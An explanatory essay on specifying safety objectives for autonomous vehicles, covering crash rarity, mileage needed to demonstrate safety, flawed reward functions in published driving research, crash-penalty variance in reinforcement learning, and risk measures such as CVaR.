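# Specifying safety objectives for autonomous vehicles when crashes are rare and dangerous trials are ruled out

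## What a safety objective is and why crashes are a poor teacher

An autonomous vehicle is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Its safety objective is the part of the software's goals or constraints that expresses how much risk the car may take. Engineers either write this objective down or train the software to learn it, and in both cases it must make the car prefer low risk. Driving records are of limited help because they contain hardly any crashes, and nobody may cause crashes on public roads to collect more.

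A car on a two-lane road might be behind a van doing 30 miles per hour when it could do 50. If the car turns off in two miles, staying behind the van would add about a minute and a half to its trip. Overtaking would save that time but put the car in the oncoming lane for several seconds, with a small chance of a collision, say one in a million.

Every driving system trades off progress against risk, whether or not anyone wrote the trade-off down. A programmer who writes "never cross the centre line" has decided that no saving of time justifies any risk of a crash. One who writes "overtake when the road is clear for 400 metres" has accepted the risk that remains at that distance, quite possibly without calculating it. A system that copies human drivers adopts their trade-off, good or bad. Stopping carries risk too. Automated cars most often respond to confusion by stopping, according to *Can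 Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020), and more than half of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2018 involved a rear-end collision.

### The working parts

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides the car's work into sensing, planning and acting. The choice about the van is part of planning and is determined by the policy, a function that maps what the car perceives (the van, the bend ahead, the headlights in the distance) to what the car does. Programmers can write a policy by hand, have a computer learn one from data, or combine the two.

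A reward function scores each step of a drive, adding a little for progress and subtracting some for harsh braking and a great deal for a crash. A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, a computer improves the policy by trial and error to raise its expected total reward. It often does this with a Q-function, which estimates the long-run reward of taking action a in situation s. A natural policy then picks the action with the highest estimate, π(s) = argmax Q(s, a). If the estimate for overtaking is even slightly higher than the estimate for staying in lane, the car pulls out, so its choice can depend on whether the estimates give a one-in-a-million collision its proper weight.

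Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. It needs no reward function, so it includes no explicit measure of how bad a crash is. A recording may show a driver waiting behind a van, but not what would have happened if she had pulled out. Developers can also train and test a policy in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody, but the results are reliable only if the simulated traffic is realistic.

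Developers design a driving system for an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is meant to drive. One system's domain may exclude night driving and heavy rain, and another's may exclude left turns or roundabouts, so a crash rate means little without a description of the domain it comes from.

### Three meanings of "safety objective"

"Safety objective" can mean what the car optimises, the constraints it must never violate, or the standard by which people judge it. These meanings are easy to confuse, and a system can do well on one while failing another.

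The car optimises the reward function, or a substitute for it. For the van, that might be minutes saved minus a penalty for crashing. If the penalty is too small, a policy can maximise this function and still be dangerous.

A hard constraint is a condition the car's planned path must always satisfy, however much reward is lost as a result. One example is "Do not enter the oncoming lane unless the road is clear for 400 metres". A car can obey every constraint on its list and still drive badly, because a short list can't cover everything that happens on the road. In an extreme example recounted in Issues in Science and Technology, Laura Fraade-Blanar of the research institute RAND pointed out that a car could conform to every US federal vehicle standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", since those standards don't cover how the car drives.

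People usually judge the car by a rate, such as deaths per mile compared with human drivers. This standard applies to the finished system and need not appear anywhere in the software. There is little agreement on what the standard should be.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for two versions of the safety requirement. Let x be a scenario the car might meet, and let f(x) be 1 if the outcome is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The strict version requires that f(x) = 0 for every possible x. The probabilistic version requires that the failure rate, which is the average of f(x) weighted by how often each scenario really occurs, stays below a threshold θ.

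No car on a shared road can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it. A strict safety objective, meaning one that allows no failures, therefore has to define failure more narrowly, for example as causing a crash. The alternative is to allow failures up to some threshold, and then somebody has to check whether the car is below it.

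The same paper distinguishes functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software such as a dead sensor, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. A car with perfect sensors that pulls out into too short a gap has failed at nominal safety, which is the kind the safety objective addresses.

### How rare crashes are

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or about one every 530,000 miles. About one in 170 of those crashes (36,297) was fatal. The fatal crashes killed 39,254 people, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. The death rate has since fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, or one death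 every 91 million miles, and FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a national rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026.

Most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to NHTSA data cited by the National Safety Council, those 6.18 million crashes involved about 10.9 million drivers, so a given car is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. The official count also leaves out the many crashes that are never reported to the police. Including those, the council estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, a little over twice that count. Deaths are much less likely to go uncounted, which is one reason analysts rely on them even though they are rare.

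Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, estimates that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At the 2025 death rate, there is one death for about every 107 lifetimes of driving.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has driven n miles without killing anyone. How dangerous could it still be?

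If each mile independently carries the same probability p of a fatal event, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. That chance is 5% when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, so p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, n clean miles would have less than a 5% chance. This is why the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n when there are no events in n trials. The trials can be miles, hours or overtakes, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

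In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. They worked with the equivalent formula C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the confidence level and R = 1 − p is the chance of getting through one mile without failure. The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles, all of them free of deaths. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. (Americans together cover that distance in about 44 minutes.)

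That is the least demanding case, because it shows only that the car is probably no worse than a human and requires that no deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to measure the rate to within 20%, and what it would take to show with 95% confidence that a car 20% safer than human drivers is safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Miles needed to show that the car's rate is | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
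|---|---|---|---|
| at most the human rate, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| lower than the human rate, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage requirements in the right-hand columns are easier to meet than those in the left. A large fleet can measure its overall rate of ordinary crashes, but death rates are the hardest to measure. The closer cars get to the human rate, the more data it takes to detect a difference. If the true improvement is 5% rather than 20%, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

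The 275 million miles needed in the easiest case assume no deaths. With one death, the same binomial reasoning replaces the 3 in the rule with about 4.7, and the requirement rises to 435 million miles. Waymo, the only fleet that has come near the target, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But those miles include the death of a motorcyclist in September 2025. He ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit him, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The zero-event formula no longer applies, whoever was at fault, and Clubic notes that Waymo still lacks the miles to report fatal crashes separately.

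The number of miles needed also depends on the human benchmark. In NHTSA's 2025 estimates, the rate runs from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 638 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than Rhode Island's, but only 189 million for New Mexico's. A fleet could also reach either total on empty roads. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) criticizes companies for reporting how many miles they have driven without disclosing the traffic, the weather or the time of day.

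### The test that a bad car passes

Lemma 1 in the Mobileye paper concerns a system that has crash probability p per trial, where p is below 0.1, and is tested for 1/p trials. If the crash probability is one in a million per hour, for example, the test lasts a million hours. The chance of completing the test without a crash is (1 − p)^(1/p). Since 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) for p in this range, that chance is at least e^(−2), about 13.5%, however small p is.

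The true chance of seeing no crash in 1/p trials is higher than this bound, between 35% and 37% for any p below 0.1. A system that crashes on average once in a million hours therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of completing a million-hour test without a crash. A perfect system would produce the same record, so a fixed procedure that uses only the record must give both systems the same verdict. Longer tests reduce this chance, which falls to 5% at 3/p trials, as in the rule of three.

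Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye assume a human fatality rate of one per million hours and an average speed of 30 miles per hour, which gives 30 million miles of test driving. RAND's figure is 275 million. The estimates are consistent, because two differences account for the roughly ninefold gap. The Mobileye figure is one divided by the fatality rate per mile, which the paper treats as a minimum, and 95% confidence takes three times as many miles. Mobileye's assumed fatality rate is also about three times RAND's.

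Mobileye wants self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, with one death per billion hours, which raises the minimum test distance to 30 billion miles. It adds that if a single line of planning code changes, "the testing must start all over again". Mobileye had an interest in this conclusion, since its paper goes on to propose formal rules as the alternative to counting miles. The claim is also too strong if read literally, because a developer may have excellent reasons to think that a small change made nothing worse. But those reasons have to come from analyzing the change, not from the miles already driven, because the formula applies only if the same system drove all n miles.

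Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, notes that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion). He still agrees with its conclusion that if accident-free driving is the only evidence, one has to wait a long time.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also includes the objection that RAND's fleet of 100 cars is oddly small. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. The arithmetic is correct, but RAND asked what a developer could show before release, and a product with 100,000 cars on the road is already on sale. The developer would also have to leave the software unchanged for 14 years, which is a long time.

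### Why so little reaches the policy

Learning a driving policy from crashes is harder than using them to check a finished system, because learning requires more than an overall crash rate. It requires comparing the risks of specific choices, such as whether overtaking with a particular gap and in particular light is riskier than waiting. Even the common types of crash are rare once they are divided among all such situations.

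Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bold policy crashes once in 500,000 overtakes and a careful one once in a million. A developer records 100,000 overtakes by each. The chance of recording no crashes is 82% for the bold policy and 90% for the careful one, so in about three cases out of four neither record contains a crash. Both records do contain journey times, and the bold policy's are shorter, so a learning algorithm that relies on these records will rate it higher. Increasing the crash penalty in the reward function doesn't help, because the penalty is never applied in a record without crashes.

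He and colleagues call this the curse of rarity. Most driving data carry little information about the events that matter, and the estimates reinforcement learning uses to adjust a policy become noisier as those events become rarer. Imitation learning has a similar problem, because nearly all recorded overtakes end well, even the foolish ones, so their outcomes rarely show which ones a vehicle shouldn't copy.

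### Why nobody can go and collect the crashes

Engineers in other fields can study rare failures by causing them, for example by loading beams until they break. Car makers do crash cars into barriers with dummies on board, but these tests show how well a car protects the people inside it, not how other people respond to what the car does. Developers need to know, for instance, whether an oncoming driver will brake or a van will speed up halfway through the overtake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that the need to see such responses is why learner drivers take their test on real roads and not on a closed track. To study these responses by experiment, a developer would have to send cars into gaps that may be too short and count the collisions, endangering people in other cars who never agreed to take part. Risk to life and property limits real-world testing, as do time and money, according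 to He and colleagues. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths.

Careful road testing also produces few crashes to learn from. Test cars have almost always had a trained operator ready to take over, and a good operator takes over before the crash. The developer then has to work out what would have happened without the takeover.

Two constraints follow, and they can be stated exactly.

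A policy with crash probability p per mile will crash np times on average in n miles. If it drives n miles without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n, and only for that policy in that operating domain.

To rule out dangerous trials, we require every policy that drives on public roads, including one still in training, to have a crash probability per mile there of at most p_max, a permitted limit, under whatever supervision it has. The developer must have good grounds for believing this before the drive begins. In n miles of road development, the developer can therefore expect at most n × p_max crashes to learn from.

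## How heavily a crash must count, and why the penalty is hard to learn from

The simplest safety objective adds up points for progress and subtracts a penalty, r, if the car crashes. If the designer chooses a small r, the highest-scoring policy may crash far too often, but with a large r, a learning algorithm needs a huge number of drives to identify the highest-scoring policy.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the total reward from one drive its return. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every return by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the size of the crash penalty r relative to the points for progress matters. A penalty of 10 is severe if the car earns one point for completing a trip, but trivial if it earns one point for every metre.

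### What published reward functions accept

The most detailed evidence on what researchers choose comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a collaboration between Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin. It reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one the team had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and examines ten closely. Nine of those ten left out part of the specification, so the team wrote to the researchers for the rest.

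They checked for eight faults. Four are defects: the function rewards a style of driving as well as results (called reward shaping), it ranks drives in an order that people would reject, it allows more risk than people would accept, or it contains a loophole, such as points for progress that a car can collect by driving in circles. The other four are warning signs: the function omits an outcome that matters, it counts one outcome twice, its designers tuned it by trial and error, or their paper doesn't fully specify the problem. Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward function until the algorithm learned to drive to their satisfaction.

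To check the ranking, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would choose the crash. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers (in the tenth, collisions seemed to be impossible), and the car that crashed had the higher return in seven of the nine.

| Driving task | Penalty for the crash itself | Return: crash halfway | Return: parked | Return: trip completed |
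|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, after imitating humans | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway with overtaking | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving along a computed path | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
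| Racing video game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The rest of their calculation fits −2,342.)

In the CARLA function, each metre of progress earns one point, and the penalty for wrecking the car equals the points for a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash still lowers the score because it ends the trip and forfeits the points for the remaining 500 metres. Training can therefore discourage crashes when the car could have finished the trip safely, but the function fails when the choice is between a risky drive and no drive. The town-driving function with a motion planner fails differently because it deducts points for every second the car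 spends below its target speed. Staying parked until time runs out therefore loses thousands of points, compared with 50 for a crash.

Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to the racing game. Without it, the count is still six out of eight.

### The crash rate at which parking is just as good

Only the intersection and crowd functions score a parked car above a crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. Write G for the return of a drive. A policy that crashes on a fraction p of its trips has an average return of (1 − p)·G(completed) + p·G(crash). Setting this equal to G(parked) and solving for p gives

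p = [G(completed) − G(parked)] / [G(completed) − G(crash)].

(Knox and colleagues write the same equation with p as the chance of success.)

For the intersection, p is (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.165. A policy that crashes on one crossing in six scores as well as a car that stays put, and any policy that crashes less often scores better. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, the break-even rate is one collision every 110 metres. The crowd function is stricter, with p at about 0.038, or one crash in every 26 trips of 40 metres. This is about one crash per kilometre.

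For comparison, Knox and colleagues used US crash rates by age. They estimated the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying that age group's rate by 37, a published estimate of the extra risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Even the strictest, the crowd function, would score driving above parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenager. It scores driving and parking equally at one crash per kilometre, while an average US car goes roughly 480,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes.

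The comparison is rough. The human rates cover only crashes reported to the police, while the reward functions penalise any collision. But the National Safety Council's estimate of all crashes is only a little over twice the police count, which is too small a difference to explain much of a factor of 2,000. Knox and colleagues also had to guess some trip lengths, and they ignored discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for slightly less. They expect other assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall result, which seems right given gaps this large. The comparison doesn't show how companies score the cars they put on the road, since all of these functions come from published research.

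### Would a heavier penalty teach the car to stay parked?

A high crash penalty can halt training, which gives researchers a reason to keep it low. Suppose a completed trip is worth one point, staying parked is worth nothing, and a half-trained policy crashes on one trip in 100. With any penalty above 99 points, parking has the higher average return. Parking is the right choice for a policy that crashes this often, but the policy learns nothing more about driving while the car is parked.

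Knox and colleagues suggest two ways round this objection. A developer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or can begin training with a penalty much smaller than the true one and raise it as the policy improves. In the example, the largest penalty that leaves driving worthwhile is 99 for a policy that crashes once in 100 trips and 9,999 for one that crashes once in 10,000. The developer still sets the true penalty to reflect the risk people accept. Since the smaller penalty is temporary, it doesn't change which policy is best in the end.

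This is a sensible plan, but Knox and colleagues leave demonstrating it to future work. They also don't discuss a drawback, which is that the policy hardly ever crashes by the time the penalty reaches its full size, so the algorithm has very few crashes from which to learn the effect of the full penalty.

The plan also requires a figure for the true penalty. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money, which removes the need to invent weights. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, which government agencies derive from what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020. If the minute and a half saved by overtaking the slow van is worth 50 cents, a death counts about 23 million times as much as a completed overtake. If one in 170 crashes is fatal, as in the national figures,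 and we ignore injuries and damage, the average crash counts about 140,000 times as much as the overtake. In the crowd function, the strictest in the table, the ratio is 26.

Errors in scoring progress matter too, because r has meaning only relative to progress. Awarding points for the share of the route covered is a natural choice, but it gives a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway the same score as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would rather use the taxi that cancels.

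### Whether later reward functions do better

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found similar practices in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest safety term in their review is a fixed, hand-chosen penalty for any collision, so a light bump gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some papers vary the penalty with speed or with who was hit. Most papers add the safety, progress and comfort terms together without weights. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat the warning that a car behind a stationary obstacle may score more by hitting it than by waiting, because the penalty for delay keeps growing. They found no framework for validating reward functions apart from the manual checks of Knox and colleagues.

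This is weaker evidence about recent practice than its date suggests, because Knox and colleagues had already analysed at least five of the reward functions in the review, including those for CARLA, the intersection and the crowd. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) is broader, covering around 100 papers that use CARLA. Collision penalties are among the most common reward terms in those papers. But the review classifies reward terms by purpose and by how often they apply, so a penalty of 10 falls into the same class as a penalty of 10 million. Neither review gives evidence that penalties have become large enough, but repeating the parked-car calculation on newer papers could test this.

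### How large the penalty has to be

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) asked how large the crash penalty r must be to prevent accidents. Their example is an overtaking manoeuvre whose return is between −1 and 1 without an accident and −r with one. If the probability of an accident is p, the penalty lowers the average return by p·r. When p·r is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can have a higher average return than a careful one.

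The crash penalty r must be large enough that even the worst accident-free policy scores higher than any policy that crashes with probability p or more. A timid policy that never crashes and never overtakes has a return of −1, the lowest possible without an accident. A reckless policy that crashes with probability p and otherwise scores a perfect 1 has an average return of (1 − p) − p·r. This falls below −1 only if r is greater than 2/p − 1, which is about 2/p when p is small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the condition as r ≫ 1/p, meaning r must be much greater than 1/p. They suggest 10⁻⁹ as a target for p, which puts r in the billions.

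A smaller penalty is enough when the riskier policy gains little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful policy completes 90% of its overtakes and never crashes, while a bold one completes 95% and crashes once in a million attempts. A completed overtake earns one point and staying behind the van earns nothing. Per attempt, the bold policy gains an average of 0.05 points from extra overtakes and loses an average of 10⁻⁶ × r from crashes, so the careful policy scores higher only if r exceeds 50,000. In general, r must exceed the gain in progress divided by the added crash probability. The stricter condition, r ≫ 1/p, is for a designer who doesn't know in advance how much a reckless policy might gain.

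### What a heavy penalty does to the averages

A penalty of 50,000, or slightly more, ranks the two policies correctly. But the algorithm has to estimate their average returns from a sample of drives, and the heavy penalty makes those estimates very noisy.

The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean. It equals the average of the squared return minus the square of the average return. Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper puts a lower limit on it. Crashes alone contribute p·r² to the average squared return, and the average return can't be further from zero than p·r + (1 − p). Hence

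Var(R) ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)² ≈ p·r²,

where R is the return of a drive. The approximation holds when p is small and r is at least 1/p. It also works for the overtaking example, although r there is only a twentieth of 1/p: p·r² is 10⁻⁶ × 50,000², or 2,500, and the term to subtract is only about 1.1. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is 50 points. The algorithm is trying to detect an effect of 0.05.

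Averaging over more drives reduces the noise. The standard error, the typical error of an average over n drives, is the square root of 2,500/n. To estimate the 0.05 points that the bold policy loses to crashes with a standard error of 0.025, the algorithm needs 2,500/0.025² drives. That is four million, or 4/p.

The algorithm needs only a few hundred overtakes to measure the benefit of boldness, but millions to measure the added crash penalty. If we count only whether the overtake succeeds, the variance of a single attempt is 0.90 × 0.10 for the careful policy and 0.95 × 0.05 for the bold one. These add up to 0.1375, so 220 attempts by each policy are enough to measure the difference in success rate with the same standard error of 0.025.

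In 4/p attempts, or four million, the bold policy crashes four times on average. A count of rare events that averages four has a standard deviation of two, so the standard error of the estimated crash cost is half the expected cost. Increasing r multiplies the cost and its error by the same factor, so only more crashes would make the estimate more precise.

Training algorithms usually work with batches far smaller than this. In a batch of 10,000 attempts, the bold policy has a 99% chance of no crash, and the estimate then reflects only its advantage of 0.05. In nearly all the remaining cases it crashes once, and its average falls by five points, a hundred times the advantage. Both estimates are badly wrong, and averaging enough batches to correct them again requires millions of attempts.

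If the bold policy crashes only once in a billion attempts (p = 10⁻⁹), r has to exceed 50 million. The variance rises to 2.5 million, and reaching the same precision requires four billion overtakes. At ten seconds each, one car overtaking without a break would need about 15 months for the four million attempts and nearly 1,270 years for the four billion. These figures are for comparing two fixed policies on one manoeuvre, and training has to compare many policies.

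### From averages to gradients

Many algorithms train a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise the average return fastest. A common method, policy gradient, estimates this direction from sample drives. For each drive, the algorithm computes the parameter changes that would make the car's actions more likely and multiplies them by the return. Actions from high-scoring drives become more likely, and those from low-scoring drives less likely.

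A crash therefore counts heavily against every decision in its drive, including the sensible ones. In the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used as a demonstration, a drive has about 250 steps, all of which would be penalised for a crash at the end. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the typical return, from each drive's return. This leaves the average gradient unchanged and usually reduces the noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it isn't enough here because the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns. Subtracting a constant also leaves the gap between a crash and a completed overtake at 50,001 points.

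They also argue, more simply, that any algorithm that learns by optimising the average return needs at least about 1/p drives, where p is the probability of a crash on each drive, because it takes about that many drives on average to sample one crash. Their remedy is to enforce safety through hard constraints outside the learned part of the policy.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), which gave the problem its name, divides the training data into ordinary driving and a small proportion ρ of critical events. By definition, the contributions of ordinary driving to the gradient estimate average out to zero, so everything the algorithm needs to learn about safety is in the critical events. But individual ordinary samples still add noise, and if ρ is one in a million, there are about a million of them for each critical event.

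Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that sets every contribution from ordinary driving to zero. Both are correct on average. They prove that the usual estimate's variance is never smaller than the other's and, under one further assumption, is at least 1/ρ times as large. Under that assumption, if ρ is one in a million, the noise from ordinary driving multiplies the variance by at least a million.

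The further assumption is that the squared size of a contribution is unrelated to whether the event is critical. Liu and Feng think this is plausible early in training, when a neural network's starting values are random. But it doesn't fit a heavy crash penalty. If r is 50,000 and an ordinary return is about 1, the squared return of a crash is 2.5 billion times that of an ordinary drive. Nearly all the variance then comes from crashes, so removing the noise of ordinary driving makes little difference.

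A rough calculation connects the theorem to Lemma 3. Suppose ordinary drives contribute a variance of 1 and crashes contribute p·r², while the effect to be measured is p·r. The standard error equals the effect when

n = (1 + p·r²)/(p·r)² = 1/p + 1/(p·r)².

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a penalty of 1, n is about a trillion, because ordinary variation obscures the effect of crashes. Raising the penalty to 1,000 reduces n to two million, and raising it to 50,000 reduces n to just over one million. A heavier penalty makes crashes easier to learn from, but no penalty can bring n below 1/p, because the data must still contain crashes.

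Collecting only crashes wouldn't be enough either. Liu and Feng point out that the critical events must also include near misses, because the algorithm has to compare driving that led to a crash with driving that avoided one. Much of the driving before a crash may also be uninformative, because nothing dangerous has happened yet.

### Does the variance grow exponentially?

In their 2025 paper on provable safety, He and colleagues make the stronger claim that the variance of the policy gradient "grows exponentially with the rarity of safety-critical data". Lemma 3 doesn't support this if rarity means 1/p, the average number of drives between crashes.

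With a fixed penalty r, p·r² gets smaller as crashes become rarer. The variance grows only because the designer has to raise r to keep rare crashes from becoming negligible. If r = c/p for some constant c, the variance is c²/p. In the overtaking example, when crashes became a thousand times rarer, the variance rose by the same factor, from 2,500 to 2.5 million. Liu and Feng's factor of 1/ρ grows in the same proportion.

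Exponential growth would be far worse. If the variance doubled whenever the average interval between crashes grew by ten drives, going from one crash in 100 drives to one in 1,000 would double it 90 times. The claim of exponential growth is correct only if we measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/p, since each extra zero multiplies the variance by ten. He and colleagues may have meant this, but a reader could easily conclude that collecting more data is hopeless. With proportional growth, a tenfold reduction in the crash rate calls for about ten times as many drives, which is difficult but not hopeless.

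Liu and Feng cite a finding that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe the traffic, not with the rarity of crashes.

### Which assumptions can go

Both the argument for r ≫ 1/p and the minimum of 1/p drives depend on assumptions that a developer may be able to drop.

An algorithm that learns from realistic traffic meets dangerous events only as often as they occur on real roads. A simulator can stage them far more often. If it raises the bold policy's crash rate from one in a million to one in 100, four crashes take about 400 attempts instead of four million. The developer then has to correct for the exaggerated danger, for instance by importance sampling.

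Progress and safety don't have to go into a single score. A developer can maximise progress subject to a separate limit on the crash rate, or put the goals in strict order. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system that ranks correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort, each with its own threshold. Separating progress from safety removes r and keeps crash noise out of the progress comparison. Comparing two policies' progress then again takes only 220 attempts by each. Crashes are still just as rare, however, so checking the limit on the crash rate from ordinary drives still takes about 4/p attempts for the same relative precision.

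Engineers can specify safety as hard constraints instead of having the algorithm learn it. In the design that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, the algorithm learns choices such as which cars to give way to, and a conventional planner then looks for a path that satisfies the constraints. The algorithm no longer needs to experience crashes to learn that they are bad, but engineers have to write constraints that prevent them.

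Finally, the 1/p minimum assumes that uneventful driving reveals nothing about danger, but people do learn from it. Liu and Feng note that human drivers usually train for less than 100 hours, and most presumably finish without crashing. They already know a good deal about how heavy objects move and how other people behave. Liu and Feng suggest that future AI systems might similarly infer the dangerous cases from the ordinary ones, but they consider using such knowledge in safety-critical systems an open problem.

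## Measures of risk: expected harm, tail risk and limits on probability

A developer who separates safety from progress still has to specify how to measure safety. Engineers have four main measures, and which of two policies is safer can depend on the measure used.

Expected harm is the sum Σ pᵢHᵢ over everyone exposed, where pᵢ is the probability that person i is in a collision and Hᵢ is the harm the collision would do to that person.

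Tail risk, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over the worst fraction α of trips. Let L be the loss from a trip, which is zero if nothing goes wrong. Then

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where q(u) is the loss that a fraction u of trips do not exceed. For α = 5%, this is the average loss over the worst 50 trips in every 1,000.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a crash, P(crash) ≤ δ, with δ stated per trip, hour or mile. The probabilistic requirement of He and colleagues has this form.

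The fourth is a limit on expected cost. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, made up of situations, actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a budget d. The policy π must

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the average total reward per drive and J_C the average total cost. If a drive costs 1 when it includes a crash and 0 otherwise, this is a chance constraint again. But the designer can also charge for harm or for driving too close, which makes this version more flexible.

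### Two policies with the same average loss

Suppose policy A causes a loss of 1, perhaps a dented bumper, on one trip in 1,000. Policy B causes a loss of 1,000 on one trip in a million.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of trips | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst one in a million | 1 | 1,000 |
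| Probability of any loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Probability of a loss of 100 or more | 0 | 1 in a million |

When the worst fraction α of trips includes every trip with a loss, CVaR is the expected loss divided by α, so it is the same for both policies until α drops below 0.1%. It reaches the full size of B's loss only when α is down to one in a million. Under a chance constraint, B does better if every loss counts as a failure, and A does better if only large losses count.

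These are the true values, which a developer would have to estimate. In 100,000 trips, policy A has about 100 losses, while policy B has a 90% chance of none. If B has none, its measured loss is zero on every row of the table and it looks safer than A. Choosing a thinner tail makes the measure more sensitive to B's crash but doesn't make the crash more likely to appear in the data.

### What a tail measure changes

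CVaR does have an advantage over the average, because it ranks the careful overtaking policy above the bold one however small the crash penalty is. The bold policy completes 95% of its overtakes, and the careful one has a higher average return only if the penalty exceeds 50,000. CVaR here averages only the worst 5% of attempts, which include no completed overtakes under either policy. Over those attempts, the careful policy scores zero and the bold one scores slightly less than zero.

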